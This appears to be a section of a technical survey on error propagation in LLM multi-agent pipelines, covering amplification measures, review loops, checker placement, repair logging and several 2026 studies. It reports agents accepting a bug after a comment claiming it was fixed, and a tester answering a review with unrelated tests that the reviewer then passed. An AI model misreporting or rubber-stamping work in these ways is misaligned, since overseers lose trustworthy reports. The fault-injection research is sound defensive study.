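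When every agent reads every other agent's output, repeated discussion can also remove the independence that voting relies on. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) points out that an agent may conform to a wrong peer and keep an unsupported premise in later rounds. If five agents agree after a discussion, their agreement may therefore provide little more evidence than the first agent's answer alone.

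However, when Xie and colleagues inserted a false claim into an ordinary message without trying to make it persuasive, it almost never reached the final result. The main exception was MetaGPT on mathematics problems, where the claim got through in 46.7% of runs. Agents may have given more weight to the outdated notice because it was in their system instructions. The two experiments also differ in content and in what was counted, so comparing them can't show how much the error's position mattered.

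### What "17.2-fold amplification" measures

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* that agents working separately amplify errors 17.2-fold relative to a single agent, while a coordinator limits the amplification to 4.4-fold. The separate agents did not communicate, and a final step combined their outputs without checking them. The study covers 260 combinations of model, structure and task on six benchmarks, with models from GPT-5 nano to GPT-5, Gemini 2.0 Flash to 2.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 4.5.

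Such teams cannot fail 17 times as often as the single agent, or even twice as often, because the single agent failed 53.4% of the time. A theorem in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives another limit. If n agents work on separate parts of a task and any surviving error ruins the whole, the team fails at most n times as often as one agent. Most of Kim and colleagues' teams had three or four agents.

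An earlier version of the paper defined the factor as a ratio of failure probabilities. The current version describes it as a trace-level measure, derived by analysing the text of each run's record, and uses a single value per structure for all six benchmarks. The paper's other results show much smaller effects.

| Compared with a single agent | Separate agents | Agents with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|
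| Trace-level error factor | 17.2 | 4.4 |
| Failure rate, from average success | 1.18 times as high | 1.01 times as high |
| Factual errors | 4.6% more | 22.7% fewer, averaged over all structures with checks |

The coordinator amplifies errors by the first measure, makes almost no difference by the second and absorbs errors by the third. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for overhead such as extra messages, the trace-level factor did not significantly predict success, alone or in combination with the number of tools. The figures are evidence that some checking is better than none, but an engineer can't use them to predict how many more tasks will fail.

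Averages also hide large differences between tasks. On financial analysis, a coordinator raised success from 34.9% to about 63%, because agents could study revenue, costs and the market separately. On crafting tasks in Minecraft, it lowered success from 56.8% to about 28%. Each crafting step changes the inventory that the next step depends on, and the agents used part of a fixed text budget for messages. Coordination also creates errors, such as misread messages or conflicting assignments, which occurred in 1.8% of cases with a coordinator and in 12.4% when the workers also talked to each other.

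### When a review loop absorbs errors

A loop gives an agent another chance to correct an error, but the agent needs a source of information that the error hasn't affected. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, code with broken syntax barely harmed the linear system of analyst, coder and tester, because it ran the code through a compiler. Code that ran but did the wrong thing caused more damage. In all six systems, a comment saying that a bug had been fixed could also lead agents reviewing the code to accept it with the bug still there.

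Xie and colleagues built a correction layer that intercepts messages between agents and has an independent source to check them against. The layer splits each message into separate claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. If one contradicts a confirmed claim, the layer returns the message, with the evidence, to the agent that wrote it. It forwards unsettled claims with a warning or, in stricter settings, checks them against a knowledge base using GPT-4o-mini.

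In MetaGPT tests with plain false claims, 21% of final results contained the claim when the layer was absent. The setting that used the least text reduced this to 4%. The strictest setting reduced it to zero but used about three times as much text per clean result. When agents only reviewed their own messages before sending them, 17.5% of final results contained the claim. The researchers built the knowledge base themselves, so it probably covered the test tasks better than an ordinary company's records would cover its reports.

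The layer also limited the damage from its own interventions by sending back only the claims it rejected. AGrail, a competing method, replaced every message it judged unsafe with a placeholder. It kept the false claim out of 97% of MetaGPT's results, but only 41% of tasks produced a result that was both clean and usable, compared with 92% to 95% for the correction layer. Replacing a whole message to remove one false claim also removes correct information that later agents need.

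A review loop also needs a check that the revision answers the objection. Liu and colleagues describe a team building a file-transfer program in which the reviewer asked for support for interrupted transfers and a check for incomplete files. The tester instead added tests for an unrelated function that squares numbers, and the reviewer accepted them in the next review. The original request was still in the shared store, but neither agent acted on it.

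Finally, a loop needs a stopping rule. In Huang and colleagues' tests of Camel, more discussion did not solve difficult tasks. With injected errors, conversations that produced correct code averaged 8.9 rounds, while those that failed averaged 11.6. Repeated review can also spoil correct work, as the arithmetic of verification showed. Xie and colleagues' layer therefore allows a fixed number of retries, then removes claims that still contradict the evidence and marks unresolved ones as uncertain.

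In the warehouse team, the checker could rerun the sales query without refunded orders and return the report to the writer with the new figure. If the writer still reports $4.8 million after two attempts, the checker should stop the loop and show the manager both figures.

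## Predicting a pipeline from its stages and deciding where to intervene

Putting a checker, a second source and a review loop at every stage is rarely practical, so engineers have to choose where to put them. Measurements of single stages can help them choose by predicting how the whole pipeline behaves, but only if the engineer measures each stage on the output of the stage before it.

### Why separate scores predict so little

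In *Atlas*, Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic (2026) tested two ways of predicting a pipeline's accuracy. Their simplest pipeline retrieves documents, reranks them and has a small model, such as Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 3 4B, write the answer. They varied the models and settings to make 96 versions and measured the accuracy of each.

One prediction multiplied the stages' scores on separate benchmarks. The other used a table for each pair of neighbouring stages. To build the tables, the researchers sorted each stage's outputs into four levels of quality and counted how often an input at one level led to an output at another. Chaining the tables predicts the quality of the final answer. This method extends the two-state model of right and wrong content to four states, measured separately for each pair of stages.

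The table shows rank correlations between predicted and measured accuracy. A value of 1 means the two orders match, and a negative value means the prediction tends to reverse the true order.

| Pipeline | Separate scores multiplied | Tables chained |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval and answer | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| With a choice between a small and a large model | 0.19 | 0.92 |
| With a review loop | −0.37 | 0.78 |
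| With both | 0.07 | 0.88 |

Simpler formulas that drew on the same measurements as the tables reached 0.29 to 0.62, so the chaining itself helped.

The loop was harder to predict because the method applied the same table in every round. After three rounds, predicted accuracy differed by at most 0.03 between pipelines with better and worse retrieval, but measured accuracy differed by up to 0.36. The two-state model has the same flaw, since a constant correction rate leads to the same final error rate from any starting point. In the real loop, answers based on poor documents probably stayed poor because reviewing them again didn't supply the missing facts.

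Errors from earlier stages can also hide how well an agent handles a later one. *ResearchFlow-Eval* (2026) scored automated research systems on full projects and on single stages that started from clean input. Clean input raised the overall scores of three systems by 12 to 21 points on average. But correcting one earlier stage may not help if other errors remain. In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 could do the final statistical comparison as a separate task but never in a full run, even when they were given correct body-tracking data partway through.

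### Two maps for each agent

REPA, the method that *From Local Errors to System Failures* introduced, makes similar predictions for teams of agents. It describes each agent with two maps. The input map, A, shows how errors in the task and in other agents' messages combine in what the agent reads. The response map, M, shows how the agent's output then changes:

change in input = A × changes in everything the agent reads

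change in output = M × change in input

Suppose an injected error has changed one report by 0.4 and another by 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, and an agent reads both. If A gives each report a weight of 0.5, the agent's input has changed by 0.3. If M is 0.6, the agent's output changes by 0.18, and REPA uses that figure to predict the next agent's input. M is therefore a gain, while A accounts for errors that barely reach the agent. In practice, A and M are tables of numbers, because REPA tracks four kinds of error (false facts, invented content, departures from the source and irrelevant material) and one kind can lead to another.

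The researchers tested six workflows: a line, parallel voting, debate, a hierarchy, a feedback loop and a mesh of connected agents. They built them on Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-122B. They ran each question with and without an injected error, and a language model called the observer scored the differences. They fitted the maps on one set of questions, then used REPA to predict the change in the final answer on new ones, giving it only the initial change and the structure of the workflow.

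| Prediction method | Rank correlation | Average error in size |
|---|---|---|
| One number for the whole workflow | 0.04 to 0.27 | 0.27 to 0.29 |
| One table for the whole workflow | 0.36 to 0.58 | 0.25 to 0.26 |
| REPA | 0.83 to 0.85 | 0.22 to 0.24 |

REPA was good at ranking how far errors would spread, but poor at predicting the size of the change. Its average error was about 0.23, which is large on this scale and only slightly better than the simpler table's. Results also varied by subject across ten sets of questions, with rank correlations from 0.50 to 0.93 and errors in predicted size from 0.02 to 0.49.

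Part of REPA's lead may come from extra information, since it accounts for where an error entered, while the simpler methods pooled all entry points. The entry point matters a great deal, because false facts did far more harm when all agents received them than when only one did. Comparing REPA with a simple table for each entry point would have been fairer.

The observer's scores are another source of doubt. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro's scores were compared with those of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 200 pairs of outputs, agreement was 0.87 for false facts and 0.60 for invented content, where 1 is perfect, and weaker for the other two kinds of error. The paper acknowledges that this later audit does not validate the scores behind the table's predictions, which came from an older procedure. The older prompt included information about the injected error and told the observer not to treat it as evidence.

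Fitting the maps also takes many runs. The researchers settled on about 100 measurements per agent, or 600 for a team of six. With 100 measurements, estimates varied about a fifth as much as with five. This is the improvement expected from ordinary averaging, since √(5/100) is about 0.22. At that rate, halving the remaining variation would take four times as many measurements.

REPA's maps contain no negative numbers, so a larger error in the input can never lower the predicted change in the output. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) allows for the receiver correcting the sender's error. Its model learns how a message affects the receiver's risk of error if the sender was right, and separately if the sender was wrong, then weights the two effects by the sender's estimated risk. In tests on Qwen3 models with at most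 4 billion parameters, this made the method about five percentage points more likely, on average, to rate a wrong final answer as riskier than a right one. The method needs the receiver's output, so it can flag a finished run for review but can't predict what a new pipeline will do.

### Repairing one agent

A rough ranking may be enough to choose a repair. REPA's researchers disabled agents in six Qwen2.5-14B workflows by giving them prompts that produced only a placeholder, which cut accuracy from 32% to 17%. Restoring the original prompt of one agent, chosen with REPA, brought accuracy back to 31%.

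REPA identifies declines that an agent's sources don't explain. Suppose a researcher's output has declined by 0.8 and a writer's by 0.7, and the fitted model predicts that the researcher's decline alone would lower the writer's output by 0.6. The writer itself accounts for only 0.1 of its decline, so repairing the researcher is the better choice. In a separate test, this method found the disabled agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for choosing the agent whose output had changed most.

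These faults were unusually easy to recognise because a placeholder contains no answer. The method also needs a fault-free run of the same question for comparison. It would therefore be less useful against a plausible but wrong sales figure when the company is asking a question for the first time.

The researchers also gave retrieved passages to one agent chosen with REPA. Compared with no retrieval, accuracy rose by an average of 19 points, and the models processed 16% more text. When every agent received the passages, the models processed nearly twice as much text as when only one did. Accuracy rose by another two points for Qwen3.5-9B and by more for Qwen2.5-14B, but fell by four points for Qwen3.5-122B. The comparison did not include a randomly chosen agent, so the results are stronger evidence for supplying passages at one stage than for using REPA to choose that stage.

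### Where to put one checker

Suppose a pipeline has four stages that introduce 10, 2, 5 and 2 new errors per 100 runs. Stage 2 passes on every error it receives, stage 3 passes on 40% and stage 4 passes on 90%. A run can contain more than one error, so the number of errors per 100 runs is

- after stage 1: 10
- after stage 2: 10 × 1 + 2 = 12
- after stage 3: 12 × 0.4 + 5 = 9.8
- after stage 4: 9.8 × 0.9 + 2 = 10.8

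The engineer can afford one checker. Assume that it raises no false alarms and that the pipeline fixes every error it catches. The number of errors it removes from the final result is

errors present × catch rate × share that would have reached the end

The table compares a checker that catches 60% of errors anywhere with one whose catch rate falls along the chain.

| Checker after | Errors present | Would reach the end | Removed at a constant 60% | Falling catch rate | Removed at the falling rate |
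|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 10.0 | 36% | 2.2 | 90% | 3.2 |
| Stage 2 | 12.0 | 36% | 2.6 | 80% | 3.5 |
| Stage 3 | 9.8 | 90% | 5.3 | 50% | 4.4 |
| Stage 4 | 10.8 | 100% | 6.5 | 30% | 3.2 |

If a checker catches the same fraction of errors wherever it is placed, the best place for it is the end of the pipeline. An earlier checker catches some errors that stage 3 would have absorbed anyway, and misses errors that later stages introduce.

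If errors become harder to detect as figures turn into prose, the best place for the checker is after stage 3, where it removes 4.4 errors per 100 runs. It catches a smaller share of errors there than after stage 2, but most of those it catches would otherwise have reached the end of the pipeline. An engineer judging only by catch rates, or only by where errors start, would have put the checker after stage 1.

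Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Sherlock*, used fault injection to find which stages most need a checker. They collected more than 15,000 runs of over 100 workflows, mostly on instruction-following, mathematics and programming tasks. Faults in the last stage did the most harm, followed by faults in the first. Faults in the middle did the least because later stages could often correct them, whereas early misreadings of the task were harder to correct. Stages that combined many inputs were also more vulnerable.

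Ro and colleagues therefore check the last stage, then the first, then middle stages in order of how many inputs they combine. With the same budget, this raised accuracy more than placing checkers randomly or at even intervals. They mainly tested Llama 3.1 8B, and a stronger model may correct different errors. Their error injections measure how much damage an error does once it occurs, so an engineer still has to measure how often each stage makes errors and how often a checker would catch them.

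Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, measured how catch rates change along a real chain of four Gemini 2.5 Flash agents. They put 346 false figures into financial reports that passed through the chain. A program checking each of the three handoffs caught 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of them. These appear to be shares of all 346 figures, but some had disappeared by the later handoffs. Dividing by the share still present gives about 78%, 74% and 43%, a much gentler decline.

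The three checks also missed many of the same errors. If their misses had been independent, 10.6% of the false figures would have escaped all three, but 23.1% did. Checking at every handoff left 16.2% of the false figures in the final report, compared with 58.4% for a check at the end. That comparison exaggerates the benefit of early checking, because the end check could report errors but not correct them.

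### Irreversible actions and the cost of repair

The example so far counts only errors in the final result. Suppose stage 2 also pays a non-refundable deposit based on stage 1's output. Ten payments in 100 runs would then be wrong. A checker before the payment would prevent nine of them. A checker after stage 3 would prevent none, but it would remove about 1.2 more errors from the final result than the earlier checker. The earlier position is therefore better if a wrong payment does more than about 13% as much harm as a wrong final result (1.2 divided by 9).

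Late detection can also mean repeating more work. If the pipeline returns to stage 1 after every caught error, a checker after stage 1 causes nine repeated stages and prevents 3.2 final errors, or 2.8 repeated stages per error prevented. The ratio is 3.3 for a checker after stage 3 and 4.0 for one after stage 4. It is highest after stage 2, at 5.6, because the pipeline repeats so much work for errors that stage 3 would have absorbed.

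Ro and colleagues save time by letting later stages run while a checker is still working. If the checker changes the earlier output, the software may have to discard the later work. The expected waste is the chance of a change multiplied by the amount of work done in the meantime. Overlapping the stages with the checker shortened the time to a fully checked result by 22% to 49% on average, depending on the task. An irreversible action, such as a payment, should still wait for the checker's result, because discarding later work doesn't undo it.

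Going back to an earlier point doesn't help if the agent then makes the same decision. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35. In 56, the agent had a faulty plan or policy that it would have followed again. Half of the errors began within the first 18% of the run, which also favours early checks. However, the researchers recorded the earliest fault that led to each failure, so their method tends to place errors early.

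### Faults that absorption hides

When a later stage corrects an error, the user gets a good answer and nobody has a reason to fix the cause. The fault remains and may do damage when the later stage changes or fails. For example, a backup data source can hide the loss of the main one until the backup also stops working.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes how such problems built up in a personal assistant in daily use. The system ran about 40 scheduled jobs, such as writing an evening digest, and used models from eight providers, mainly Qwen3-235B. Over eight weeks, Wu investigated 22 incidents in which something was wrong but all automatic checks reported success. These incidents included at least 28 failures whose error signal never reached a person in a usable form. The incidents stayed hidden for 13 hours to 60 days.

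Several incidents began with a fallback, a substitute that keeps a system working after a failure. One program couldn't find a file it needed, so it switched to a mode without filtering and ran that way for five days. Nobody read the log message that recorded the switch. In another case, a model failed to write a weekly review, so a simple program filled the review with leftover headings. The job kept running, and its status file still recorded that a model had written the review.

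Other signals lost information as they passed from one program to the next. The evening digest failed for two days because the backup provider's free quota had run out. The provider's reply included that reason, but three programs in a row dropped part of the message, and the owner received only "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway".

Error messages can also become false content. In one job, a faulty character caused requests to fail, and another program stored the error messages where a model's input notes should have been. The model turned them into an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the system sent to the owner as a normal report. Sending the error messages to a separate channel would have prevented the false report.

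A person reading the system's output discovered about 70% of the failures, even though the system had 4,286 automated tests. Wu reviewed 15 incidents and found that the existing checks could not have fully prevented any of them. Checks added afterwards would have stopped 13 of the 15 from recurring. These figures don't show how often tests miss errors in general, because Wu included only incidents that had escaped them. They also come from one system, and its owner and an AI assistant classified the incidents without independent reviewers.

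### What to log when a stage corrects an error

A log of corrections lets a pipeline absorb an error without hiding its cause. Wu's incidents suggest what each entry should contain. The table shows an entry for the warehouse agent.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Value received and value passed on | $4.8 million, then $4.4 million |
| Source of each value | First sales query, then a second query without refunds |
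| Reason for the correction | Monthly totals add up to $4.4 million |
| Original error message, in full | None, because the first query reported success |
| Earlier uses of the wrong value | A growth figure of 20% in the agent's notes |
| Versions of the model, prompt and tool | The versions in use during this run |

With this entry, an employee can repair the first query and remove the false growth figure, which an entry reading only "Sales corrected" would not allow. The log should also record any fallback, even if its answer is right. If a check returns nothing, the log should show whether it ran and found nothing or was denied access. In Wu's longest incident, diagnostic tools had been denied access to a disk, and the system recorded their empty results as normal.

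The number of corrections can reveal a growing fault before the final results do. Suppose stage 1 in the four-stage example starts introducing 20 errors per 100 runs instead of 10. Final errors rise by a third, from 10.8 to 14.4. If stage 3 detects and corrects every error it absorbs, its corrections rise by 83%, from 7.2 to 13.2. The corrections are also visible immediately, while someone has to check the final results to find the remaining errors. An alert should therefore trigger when corrections rise, even if the answers still look good.

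Some absorbed errors leave no correction to log, as when a summary happens to omit a wrong figure. To find them, an engineer has to check samples of the intermediate outputs, as Nilayam and Nayak did when they found how much System Q's reranker varied between identical runs.

The log also needs testing. In Wu's system, 67 checks had run empty code for months and always passed. Wu found them after deliberately breaking a rule and seeing the new check for it still pass. An engineer can inject a known error and confirm that the correction appears in the log and the alert reaches a person. Log entries should stay out of the text that later models read, unless a stage needs them and can tell them apart from ordinary data.

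### Measuring again after a change

A stage's absorption rate depends on the model and prompt it uses and on the errors it receives. A new model at stage 1 might write the wrong sales figure just as often but stop listing the monthly totals beside it. Stage 2 would then correct fewer errors even though nobody had changed it.

In *Repairs for Whom?*, Liao and Liang (2026) show that one model can be a poor substitute for another when choosing repairs. They took failed runs of Qwen2.5-7B on simulated household tasks and looked for the single action whose replacement would help most. They compared the options by having a model continue from each one several times. When the larger Qwen2.5-14B ran these continuations instead of the 7B model, the chosen repairs raised the 7B model's success rate by 25 percentage points less. Twenty continuations per option with the 14B model were no more useful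 for choosing repairs than two with the 7B model. When Qwen3.5-4B chose repairs for Qwen3.5-2B on customer-service tasks, the loss was only three points, but the choice of repair mattered much less there.

Further training of Qwen2.5-7B caused an even larger mismatch than switching to Qwen2.5-14B. After one round of training on successful repairs, the new versions were worse at identifying what would help the old one, and their choices lowered its score by 55 to 60 points. They showed little preference between repairs that made a large difference to the old version. Liao and Liang recommend labelling each repair with the exact model version used to test it, and count the prompt and sampling settings as part of what the test measured.

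Nilayam and Nayak likewise treat gains as valid only for the current configuration. When one stage changes, they propose retesting every later stage where the product of the gains along the path to it exceeds a chosen limit. These products predicted the measured effects well in one of their pipelines but badly in another, so it is safer to use them to decide which stages to test first than to decide which to skip.
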